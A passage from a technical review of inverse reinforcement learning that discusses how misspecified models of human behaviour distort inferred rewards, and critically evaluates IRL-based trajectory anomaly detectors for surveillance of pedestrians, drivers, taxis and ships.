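A behavioural model compares what a person did with what they could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the observer is wrong about the alternatives. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a customer buys the expensive one with flashy packaging because they didn't notice the other. A robot that assumes the customer saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

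The fence from the previous section shows the same error in surveillance. Suppose the gap in it is a gate that staff lock at six each evening, and all the recordings were made after that. Everyone takes the 10-step route around the fence because the gate is locked. The model treats the 6-step route through the gate as open, so fitting lowers the gate's weight to explain the detour. If fitting stops at a weight of −8, the model gives a morning visitor a 2% probability of using the open gate. If people don't mind gates, 98% of them will use it, and an alarm for improbable routes will go off for nearly everybody.

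Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four small grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. They measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses by planning with this inference instead of one based on the correct set. The median was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the error often made no difference to the robot's plan. The averages differed a great deal:

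| What the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|
| All the person's options, plus a better one they didn't have | 0.23 |
| A better option they didn't have, but not all of their real ones | 2.06 |

The larger average comes from a few very bad cases among 24, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For instance, suppose a visitor with a pram can reach a shop only by a long ramp or an even longer road, and takes the ramp. If the software's assumed options are the ramp, some steps and a short cut across the grass, but not the road, the ramp is the longest of the three. The natural inference is that the visitor likes long walks, when they were actually trying to keep the walk short.

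Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. Two shortcuts common in maximum-entropy IRL, summing over only reasonable routes and estimating the sum from a sample, conflict with this advice because they leave out options that people have. A larger set doesn't help with the locked gate, where the assumed set is already too large.

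A mismatch is easy to notice when somebody takes a route that the software considers impossible, such as climbing over a wall. The assumed set of routes must then be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default. A model that assumes noisy optimality over a complete grid rarely gives such a clear signal, because it gives some probability to every step to a neighbouring square.

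### What they knew

People also act on information that the sensor doesn't record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors correctly prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data set lacks blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

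Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest amount of hidden information that would make the recorded decisions look near-optimal. This indicates how much information may be missing, but not what it is. The method also assumes that the decision-makers can be trusted, which is easier to justify for intensive care doctors than for everyone who crosses a car park.

In traffic, the missing information is often something the driver can see and the observer can't. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compared a method that allows for hidden vehicles with one that considers only goals. Of the methods tested, the goals-only one gave the driver's true goal the lowest probability. A car that slows for a hidden vehicle can look as if it is about to turn, and in a model that leaves out hidden vehicles, only a goal can explain the braking.

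The opposite mistake is to assume that people know more than they do. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the software assumes the person knew it was closed, it can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it infers another goal, such as a wish to go for a walk. Likewise, a visitor who tries the office door on a Sunday and turns back may only have forgotten the opening hours, but if the software assumes the visitor knew them, the track would suggest a deliberate trip to a locked door.

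### Good predictions and wrong goals

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model with the wrong goals can still predict well, so even a lot of data may not expose these errors. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a small error in how it represents the plan can bring it below 99%, and choosing the more accurate model then means choosing the wrong goal.

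The same thing can happen within one walk. If a thief takes 100 steps through the car park and spends only three of them looking into a car, a model of somebody going to the bus stop can predict the other 97 correctly. A model of a thief does better only if it gets the choice of car roughly right. The three steps that matter most to the operator contribute very little to the accuracy score. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying and concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which requires some idea in advance of what the goals might be.

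They also consider the objection that a model with the right goal should predict finer details better, such as how someone does the boring task. They reply that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to believe in the structure. On the Arctic ship tracks, sequence networks with no explicit goals also predicted the next move better than any of the IRL models.

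In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. By day six, a model that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring, and a recording that stopped there would contain nothing to contradict it. When she finishes the task on day nine, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

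Surveillance recordings often stop before a person's plan is complete, because a camera at one site captures only short pieces of many people's days. Steinhardt and Evans warn that such snapshots make it hard to tell whether people have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan. Someone who sits in a parked car for an hour may be waiting for a passenger, putting off a dentist's appointment or watching a building, and the recording may end before they get out.

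### Which wrong assumptions does a model tolerate?

No behavioural model is exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use proofs to determine how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes wrong too. They suppose that a person turns a true reward into a policy by one rule, while the analyst assumes another rule and finds a reward that would produce the same policy under it. They also assume unlimited data, so any error comes from the analyst's assumption or from different rewards fitting the data equally well.

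An inferred reward can be judged correct by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Assumed behavioural model | Same optimal policies if... | Same ranking of policies if... |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | the assumption is exactly right | not guaranteed, even then |
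| Noisy optimality, based on an action's long-run value | people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | the errors meet a condition with no simple description | only the noise level is wrong |

A model that assumes noisy optimality can be fairly wrong about how people make mistakes and still meet the weaker standard. It meets the standard for a walker who takes the best step 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random, even though it assumes a different pattern of mistakes. It doesn't meet the standard for the employee who goes to the wrong door every Saturday, because the employee's most common action on Saturdays isn't the best one.

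Assuming the wrong noise level does little harm because the inferred reward changes scale to compensate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if people are half as consistent as the analyst assumes, the inferred reward is half as large. The paper's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 50% error in the noise level allows 25 times as much loss as a 10% error.

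Skalse and Abate find no such tolerance for errors in the discount factor or in the rule for which state follows from which action. For example, suppose a walker can go to the shop directly or by way of a bench, and the reward is changed to give 95 more points for stepping to the bench and 100 fewer for stepping away from it. If the walker's discount factor is 0.95, the later loss is worth 95 points now, so the changes cancel and the walker behaves as before. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.90 values the loss at 90 points, so the bench route looks 5 points better than it did before the change. Reversing the signs makes it look 5 points worse, and scaling up both numbers widens the gap without limit.

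Two people with these rewards would therefore produce identical recordings, although at the analyst's discount factor one reward favours the bench and the other penalises it. The fitting procedure infers the same reward for both people, and that reward can't be close to both of the true ones.

The 2023 paper requires exact agreement and leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount factor gives only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. No matter how small the error in the discount factor or the transition rule, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to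 the true one. The transition rule is fairly easy to get right for a pedestrian on a good map, but not for a small boat in a current.

They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. One walker might slightly prefer the ramp to the steps and take it 50.25% of the time, while another slightly prefers the steps and takes the ramp 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an analyst would need tens of thousands of walks to tell them apart. The difference hardly affects forecasts at the same site, which are close to 50% for both walkers, but it matters if the operator wants to say what the person prefers or if software uses the reward to plan in a new place.

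These are worst-case results, so a single awkward pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee, even though a bench worth 95 points on arrival and −100 on departure is an implausible human preference. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the rewards considered could remove some of the bad cases. The car-park reward already excludes this one because none of its four features can represent such a bench. But the limited set must still contain the true reward, and it is most likely to omit the reward of a person with a new goal.

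### Small biases and large errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any recording there could be a person whose behaviour is extremely close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

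In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and has a reward that favours either high numbers or low ones. Suppose someone who prefers low numbers hugely overvalues a very narrow range around 1, and the recording contains only one choice, 1. The software infers a strong preference for high numbers, even though the range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the assumed model.

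Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. That seems right for demonstrators who are trying to teach a robot, but it is less reassuring in surveillance, where someone who knows the camera's field of view can walk like a shopper inside it and do as they please elsewhere. Their behaviour then departs from their real goal exactly where the camera records it. Anschel and Keren rule this out by assuming that the observer's presence does not affect people's actions.

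The positive result bounds the error on average over possible recordings:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones in the states the person visits. The bound on the squared distance is proportional to $D$, so reducing $D$ to a quarter halves the bound on the distance itself.

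The result requires a single best-fitting reward, which IRL often lacks, and policies that are strongly log-concave in the reward weights. Strong log-concavity means roughly that the log-probability of an action curves downwards everywhere as a weight changes, by at least $c$. Hong and colleagues explain this intuitively as requiring that once raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They also construct a 3 × 3 grid where a near-optimal policy violates this condition.

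The fence example shows how the second condition can fail for new behaviour. In maximum-entropy IRL, the curvature for the weight of the gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of using the gap. At $p=0.5$ this is 0.25, and at $p=0.02$ it is about 0.02, which makes the bound more than twelve times as loose. If the training scenes contain no gap, the curvature is zero, so there is no valid $c$ and the bound does not constrain the weight that determines what happens at the new site.

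The experiments support the optimistic view within these limits. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted or were still learning a task. Smaller errors in the behavioural model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, and they saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a huge error in the estimate.

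In that game the unknown reward was one number, the horizontal position of the pad. The software searched a range that contained the right answer, so the test doesn't resemble the case of a cyclist whose destination is missing from the list. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could produce "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between reward weights. Doubling every reward changes the weights greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs have weights that are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold. These objections weaken the guarantee more than they weaken the experiments, which show that better models of people helped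 in the tasks tested.

For surveillance, the two lines of work conflict less than they seem to. When visitors pursue known goals at a familiar site, improving the behavioural model is worthwhile, and the worst cases described by Skalse and Abate mostly require strange rewards. Inferring what somebody wants from a new kind of track is much less reliable, because the theoretical guarantee of small errors assumes that the recordings determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's real one. The software therefore returns an answer whether or not the behavioural model is correct.

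An analyst can get some warning of a misread goal by refitting the model with several plausible discount factors, behavioural models and sets of available routes. If the most probable goal changes between versions, the recordings don't support a firm conclusion about it. This check can still miss the error about the cyclist, because every version includes the same three destinations and may rank the shop as the most probable. To catch that error, the analyst would need to add an "other" explanation to the three destinations.

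## Does a low learned reward reliably signal unusual behaviour?

A detector can raise an alarm when a track's learned reward is too low. This avoids the rescaling that hid how badly all three destinations fitted the cyclist, and nobody has to list the destinations in advance. But the reward for an unfamiliar track is an extrapolation. In tests, some of these detectors clearly outperformed simpler methods, while others raised alarms that were wrong far more often than random guesses would be.

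### From a reward to an alarm

Oh and Iyengar, who describe their 2019 detector as the first to use IRL for finding anomalies, fit a reward either to one person or to a whole group. The state consists of the current longitude and latitude, the trip's starting point and the time since it began. The action is the velocity. A neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, maps the state and action to a reward. It has ten output heads, each of which gives its own estimate of the reward.

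The heads differ because each one learns from its own bootstrap sample of the recorded trips. The software draws trips at random, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some trips appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. If a woman took the coast road only once in the recordings, about four of the ten heads never learn from that trip. Disagreement among the heads about the coast road then indicates how much its reward depends on a single recording.

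Training also needs trips to compare the real ones with, because the sum $Z$ in the maximum-entropy formula runs over every possible trip. The detector estimates this sum from background trajectories, which are artificial trips generated by a second network, the policy. In each round, the software picks a head at random and adds new trips from the policy to a growing pool. It then adjusts the head to raise the reward of the recorded trips and lower that of the background trips. A background trip gets more weight in this step if its reward is high compared with how often the policy generates it. Finally, the software trains the policy to generate trips with a higher current reward, so its next trips should look more like the person's own.

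After training, the detector rescales the reward of each new observation into a normality score:

$$n(s,a) = \frac{\bar r(s,a) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average of the ten heads' rewards, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all observations. A score of −2 therefore means the reward is two standard deviations below average. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives people with varied habits a less extreme score for the same drop in reward. The detector scores a trip by averaging the scores of its steps.

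An alarm requires a normality score of −2 or lower. A stricter version of the detector also requires the standard deviation of the ten heads' rewards to be at most 1.5, which is meant to limit alarms to low scores that the model predicts with fairly high confidence. Oh and Iyengar chose both limits after looking at sample trips, then kept them fixed for the evaluation.

In one of those samples, a person made an odd detour and then came back by an ordinary route. The score dropped during the detour and returned to the normal range on the way back, so an operator watching a live feed could have seen where the unusual part began and ended.

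### Low reward is not the same as low probability

In maximum-entropy IRL, a route is improbable if its reward is low compared with the alternatives. The normality score instead compares the route's reward with the average of all observations. Somebody who parks in the far corner of the car park has to cross more driving lane than other visitors, so their steps may have low rewards even if everyone who parks there walks the same way. Because the 2019 detector's state includes the starting point, it can learn to allow for this, but only if the recordings contain enough trips from that corner, which they won't if the corner has just opened.

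The potentials that make rewards ambiguous can also give ordinary moves low normality scores. In the earlier ramp example, a potential of 3 changed the rewards for stepping onto and off the ramp from −1 to −4 and +2. If all other moves have a reward of −1, and one recorded move in twenty goes onto the ramp and one in twenty leaves it, the mean is still −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.95. Stepping onto the ramp then has a normality score of −3.2, well below the limit. Leaving it scores +3.2, so the two scores cancel when averaged over a complete trip. But if the camera loses the walker halfway up, only the low score is included. Such a reward is consistent with the recordings, although the detector's mild penalty on large network weights may make it less likely.

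### When the heads disagree

The second condition creates a blind spot for new behaviour. Suppose the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so that rewards and normality scores are the same. Three people then do things that the recordings don't contain:

| Rewards from the ten heads | Average | Spread | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −3 | −3 | 0 | Yes |
| Five at −6, five at 0 | −3 | 3 | No |
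| Five at −3, five at +3 | 0 | 3 | No |

The first two people have the same normality score, but the detector raises no alarm for the second because the heads disagree about that person. This avoids a false alarm if the disagreement comes from a rare but harmless trip. But an analyst would also hope to see strong disagreement when behaviour is entirely new to the model, and the rule suppresses the alarm in that case too.

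Oh and Iyengar want humans to review uncertain cases, which would fix much of the problem if the operator selects cases by the spread alone. An operator who reviews only the low scores that the second condition blocked would see the second person but miss the third, whose average is ordinary.

The ten heads can also agree when they shouldn't, because each calculates its reward from the same 16 numbers, the output of the last shared layer. If a new kind of movement produces the same 16 numbers as a familiar one, each head gives both the same reward. Bootstrapping doesn't prevent this, because it makes the heads' rewards differ for trips that are in some samples but not others, and a trip that nobody recorded is in none of them. Ten fully separate networks would vary more, but Oh and Iyengar accept less variety because sharing layers takes much less computation.

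The rule is also slightly inconsistent. The normality score doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the spread, as defined, does. The limit of 1.5 is therefore stricter for a person whose learned rewards are large.

### Results on people and taxis

The first test used GeoLife, which contains more than 17,000 GPS trajectories from 182 people over three years. Oh and Iyengar picked the ten people with the most trips and learned a separate reward for each. GeoLife has no labelled anomalies, so they added other people's trips to each person's test data and hand-labelled some of the person's own trips that looked abnormal.

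For the second test, the researchers learned a single reward from the trips of 442 taxi drivers in Porto. The anomalies were trips of more than 50 minutes, most of them across town. A detector could have found these by length alone, so they cut off the ends, and the detector had to recognise a long trip from its first part.

The paper compares the two versions of its detector with several standard methods. Local Outlier Factor flags points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. An LSTM autoencoder compresses and reconstructs sequences, then flags those it reconstructs badly. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. Anomalies made up 10% of the GeoLife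 test data.

| Method | GeoLife precision | GeoLife recall | GeoLife F1 | Porto precision | Porto recall | Porto F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.154 | 0.610 | 0.245 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| One-class SVM | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.482 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.199 | 0.720 | 0.312 | 0.871 | 0.555 | 0.678 |
| IRL, score only | 0.314 | 0.850 | 0.458 | 0.924 | 0.566 | 0.702 |
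| IRL, score and spread | 0.353 | 0.840 | 0.495 | 0.936 | 0.534 | 0.680 |

IRL did clearly better than the other methods on GeoLife. In Porto its lead over the autoencoder was small, and the version with the second condition was practically level with it. The first two methods used a software library's default settings, so tuning might have improved them.

In GeoLife, recall for each person is a multiple of a tenth, which suggests ten anomalies per person, or 100 in about 1,000 test trips. On that assumption, the score alone found 85 anomalies and raised about 188 false alarms. Adding the second condition reduced these figures to 84 and about 158, so the blind spot hardly mattered for these anomalies. In Porto, the second condition lowered the F1 score.

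Even with the second condition, about 18% of the ordinary GeoLife trips set off an alarm. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 2% would lie below −2. People evidently make many ordinary trips that a reward learned from their other trips doesn't explain. Precision also depends on how rare anomalies are, and it fell to 0.178 when the researchers reduced the share of anomalies to 5%.

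### Learning from crashes

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this kind of detector for relying on hand-set thresholds and underweighting delayed consequences. Their method, TRAP, learns from simulated drives in which a car senses its surroundings with 240 laser beams and a set of lane and roadside detectors.

TRAP doesn't assume that the demonstrations are near-optimal. The researchers add different amounts of random noise to a competent driving policy and rank the resulting drives, with more noise counting as worse. They then fit a reward so that better drives get higher totals. For two drives $A$ and $B$ with total rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the model gives the probability that $B$ is better as

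$$P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{\exp(R(B))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula for a choice between just two trajectories. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities agree with the known ranking.

The method also uses labels for crashes and for leaving the road. These are easy to get in a simulator, and there are far fewer ways for a drive to end badly than ways to drive strangely. Suppose a car starts to weave at step 60 and hits a traffic cone at step 100. The software cuts off a random stretch at the end, then makes several clips that run from the start to different points, such as steps 30, 65 and 80. Every clip keeps the crash label. A classifier trained on these clips should learn to recognise the weaving as a warning. However, the shortest clip shows only normal driving, so its crash label probably makes the classifier more prone to false alarms.

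The classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers adapted to read sequences of sensor readings, actions and learned rewards. The alarm therefore comes from the classifier, which uses the reward as one of its inputs, and not directly from a low reward. The experiments don't test TRAP without the reward, so it isn't clear how much the reward contributes.

To evaluate TRAP, Bastola and colleagues used rules to label more than 14,000 test drives for zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. They cut any crash from the end of a drive, since TRAP had learned to recognise crashes. TRAP achieved a precision of 0.754, a recall of 0.902 and an F1 of 0.822. The next best method was Isolation Forest, which flags points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. It had a higher precision of 0.949, but a recall of only 0.539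 and an F1 of 0.688.

TRAP's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous, so these anomalies are far from rare. An alarm on every drive would then have an F1 of 0.61, which makes TRAP's F1 of 0.822 less impressive than it looks. One rule flags sideways acceleration above 0.8 m/s², a level taken from a study of when passengers report discomfort. TRAP detects poor driving, which only partly overlaps with unusual driving.

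### A reproduction with the signs reversed

Much of the code for earlier IRL detectors isn't public, so Bastola and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 detector and ran it on their simulated drives. Its F1 was 0.411, and its correlation with the true labels was −0.491, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is always wrong. It detected sudden braking well but failed on nearly everything else.

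With 44% of the drives anomalous, these figures mean that the rebuilt detector flagged about 58% of the anomalous drives and 98% of the normal ones. Reversing every decision would change the correlation to +0.491 and raise the F1 to about 0.58. The detector had therefore detected a real difference between normal and anomalous driving, but it gave the anomalous driving the higher reward.

The training data could be part of the problem, because the 5,000 training drives included crashes and poor driving. If the proportions were similar to those in the test, more than two fifths of the supposedly normal examples were anomalous. Oh and Iyengar designed their method to cope with only a small proportion of anomalies in the recordings. But contaminated data should mainly make the score uninformative, not reverse it.

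A reversal means that bad driving earns more reward than good driving, and the background trajectories could have caused this. The reward is trained to separate the recorded drives from those the policy generates. If the policy drove slowly or kept far away from other cars, speed and closeness would distinguish the recordings, and the reward would favour tailgating. This is only a guess, and a sign error in the code would produce the same reversal.

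The change of input may also have mattered. The original network took seven numbers about position, time and velocity as input, while the simulated car supplies more than 260 sensor readings. The threshold is also odd, because Bastola and colleagues report searching for the one with the highest F1, yet flagging everything in the test drives would have given an F1 of 0.61. The search must have used other data or left out thresholds that flag everything.

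Running the rebuilt detector on GeoLife would show whether it can match the original results. Without that check, the reproduction is weak evidence against the 2019 figures. It is stronger evidence that a reward-based alarm can fail badly on a new kind of data, and that a fixed rule such as "low reward means unusual" fails when the learned reward is higher for unusual behaviour than for normal behaviour.

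### What the training data contains

Bastola and colleagues also removed some types of anomaly from the training drives, which comes closer to a test of never-before-seen behaviour. The table gives the F1 scores for TRAP and two methods that use no crash labels.

| Types removed from training | TRAP | Isolation Forest | Local Outlier Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.688 | 0.498 |
| Two most common | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.727 |
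| Three most common | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
| Two least common | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Three least common | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.723 |

TRAP had the highest F1 in three of the four removal settings, though it led Local Outlier Factor by only 0.001 in one of them. Isolation Forest beat it in the other, where the two most common anomaly types were missing. TRAP's large lead in the main test shrank because the simpler methods improved. These methods treat the training data as normal, so they model normal driving better when that data contains fewer anomalies. The removal settings are probably the more realistic comparison for surveillance, where an operator would try to collect mostly ordinary recordings.

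Removing the two least common types reduced TRAP's F1 from 0.822 to 0.732, but removing three left it close to 0.822, which is hard to explain. Since removing one more type raised the score by almost 0.09, a difference of 0.001 or 0.02 between methods is little reason to prefer one of them.

The F1 also covers all the test drives, not just the removed types. If the removed types made up 5% of the anomalies and TRAP missed every one, its F1 would fall only from 0.822 to about 0.80. The overall score therefore can't show whether TRAP recognised the removed types. That would require reporting recall on them separately.

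An operator can't remove anomalies from the recordings by type if nobody has labelled them. Outlier-robust IRL tries to do this automatically. In 2014, Zheng, Liu and Ni, in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, gave every recorded action its own rationality coefficient $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that states how closely the action follows the reward:

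$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\,Q(s,a'))}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At $\alpha=0$ every action is equally likely, so the recorded action provides no information about the reward. Suppose a taxi driver takes a detour whose $Q$ is 4 points lower than that of the direct road. The model gives this choice a probability of 1.8% with $\alpha=1$ and 40% with $\alpha=0.1$. The lower coefficient explains the detour much better, but it also reduces the detour's influence on the learned reward from 0.98 to 0.06, where 1 is the most influence a single action can have.

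The software alternates between estimating the coefficients and refitting the reward. Its prior strongly favours coefficients close to 1 but doesn't penalise very low ones much, which suits recordings where most drivers are reliable and a few are not. Zheng and colleagues' examples of unreliable drivers are new ones who don't know the roads yet and dishonest ones who take detours to charge more. They report that the software learns more accurate rewards than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes.

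*Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors* (Li, Shehab and colleagues, 2022) applied robust fitting to driving. According to Bastola and colleagues, the method learns one reward for the majority while identifying the outliers, but it still needs a threshold for each application.

Robust fitting keeps odd recordings from distorting the learned reward. This matters most when there are many odd recordings, because one unusual walker in a thousand hardly affects the averages. But robust fitting can also make a legitimate minority look strange. If 2% of visitors use wheelchairs and take a long ramp, the software may treat their trips as unreliable and learn only what the other 98% prefer. A wheelchair user's trip would then get a low score even though the camera had recorded hundreds of similar trips.

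### Unusual destinations and unusual routes

A trip can have an unusual destination or an unusual route, even when the other is normal. Wang, Alpcan and colleagues (2025) check for each separately in *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection*. Their software first uses the training trips to map subgoals, which are the destinations and the places where many vehicles turn. It then divides each trip into legs between subgoals.

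The first check uses inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL that learns $Q$-values directly from the recorded choices of subgoal. The detector raises an alarm if the value of the chosen subgoal is below a threshold. The threshold is fixed, so a choice can fall below it just because all the available options are poor, as with the normality score.

If the subgoal passes, a diffusion model checks the route. It adds noise to the recorded leg, then removes the noise step by step, using what it learned from normal trips between the same subgoals. This leaves an ordinary leg nearly unchanged but makes a strange one look more normal, so the detector raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the recording.

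Wang and colleagues tested this on taxi trips in Chengdu and on cargo ships, tankers and tugs in the Bass Strait, between Tasmania and mainland Australia. They made three kinds of anomaly by altering normal trips. A big detour replaces 60% of a trip, and a small detour replaces 60% of a single leg. A route switch joins the first half of one trip to the second half of another. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for each check alone and for both together.

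| Anomaly | Subgoal check only | Route check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, big detour | 96.6 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Taxis, small detour | 0 | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| Taxis, route switch | 97.7 | 55.9 | 91.4 |
| Ships, big detour | 95.0 | 66.2 | 91.1 |
| Ships, small detour | 0 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| Ships, route switch | 89.3 | 40.9 | 83.1 |

The subgoal check found no small detours, because the vehicle still passes through the expected subgoals. Here a learned measure of preference gave no signal of the unusual behaviour, and the detector needed a second model unrelated to rewards. However, the subgoal check was much better at finding route switches, where each leg looks normal and only the sequence is odd. Using both checks gave slightly lower scores than using the better one alone, presumably because each adds its own false alarms, but an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly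 to expect.

The researchers tuned every method they compared for the highest F1. Nobody can tune a detector this way for anomalies that haven't happened yet, so its performance on a new kind of behaviour could be lower. The map of subgoals is also closed, like the list of three destinations in the car park, so it wouldn't include the bicycle rack. The method would have to treat a trip there as a strange way of reaching a known subgoal, and the route check might still catch it.

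Hung, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Intention-based Behavioral Anomaly Detection*, also modelled vessels as having explicit goals, using traffic near the ports of Long Beach and San Diego. Their model, which is closely related to standard IRL, treats ports and waypoints as attracting ships, and land and other vessels as repelling them. It takes 200 candidate goals from points on recorded tracks and learns how strongly each one attracts ships. It then assigns every ship the goal, or sequence of goals, that best explains its movement, and a one-class SVM flags ships whose movement still fits badly.

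A program generated the anomalous tracks by planning routes between places that ships often visit, with a penalty for crossing busy waters. Some tracks also included loitering or a sudden change of destination, both of which interest the US Coast Guard. Hung and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary track. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

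With all types of modification included, AUC at Long Beach was 61.2% when anomalies made up 2.5% of the tracks and 88.6% when they made up 30%. At San Diego it was 49.9% and 83.9%. The detector was no better than guessing at San Diego when anomalies were rare, as they usually are in surveillance. A standard one-class SVM without goals reached 60.8% there. Hung and colleagues point out that San Diego has more open water and less consistent routes, so goals explain less of the traffic.

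The rise in AUC is suspicious, because the measure compares one anomaly with one ordinary track and shouldn't depend on how many anomalies there are. Hung and colleagues suggest that their model is more robust because it captures some of the history of past tracks. The rise could also come from the test design. They treated the artificial ships as obstacles to the other vessels, so adding more of them changed the inputs for every track in the scene.

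Loitering was harder to detect than a sudden change of destination. With 10% anomalies at Long Beach, AUC was 77.6% for loitering and 92.7% for the change of destination. A likely reason is that a loitering ship moves alternately towards and away from its goal, so these movements largely cancel out in the score. The same could happen in other models that add up progress towards a goal, for example when a person walks back and forth beside a parked car.

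### Which tests contained unseen behaviour?

Some of these tests kept the anomalous behaviour out of the training data, and others didn't:

| Test | Was the behaviour absent from training? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Iyengar, GeoLife | Mostly | The inserted trips were ordinary for somebody else, and location alone may give them away |
| Oh and Iyengar, Porto | Probably not | The training data could include long trips |
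| Bastola and colleagues, main test | No | Both sets contain the same types of poor driving |
| Bastola and colleagues, types removed | Yes, for the removed types | One score covers familiar and new types |
| Hung and colleagues | Probably | A program made the tracks, mostly between busy places |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, as complete trips | The anomalies are altered or recombined normal trips |

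Artificial anomalies are useful because the researchers know exactly which tracks are anomalous. But a detector may respond to traces of how the program made them, such as unnaturally straight segments or abrupt joins, which don't appear in the tracks of real people and ships. None of the tests followed real people who, like the cyclist and the thief, had adopted a new goal.

The tests also count almost everything unusual as an anomaly, so a detector gets full credit for flagging it. A harmless first visit to the bicycle rack would set off the same alarm, and none of the scores would count it as a mistake. An analyst could measure these false alarms with existing data. The Chengdu taxi trips end in four busy areas, so the analyst could leave all the trips to one area out of training and then count how many of those ordinary trips set off the alarm.

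## How can a learned reward be made to hold in new places and situations?

A reward that depends on longitude and latitude, like the one in Oh and Iyengar's detector, gives no basis for scoring a street that nobody in the recordings used. If the reward depends instead on a street's features, such as pavement or parked cars, an analyst can apply it wherever those features occur.

### Pavement, grass and cars

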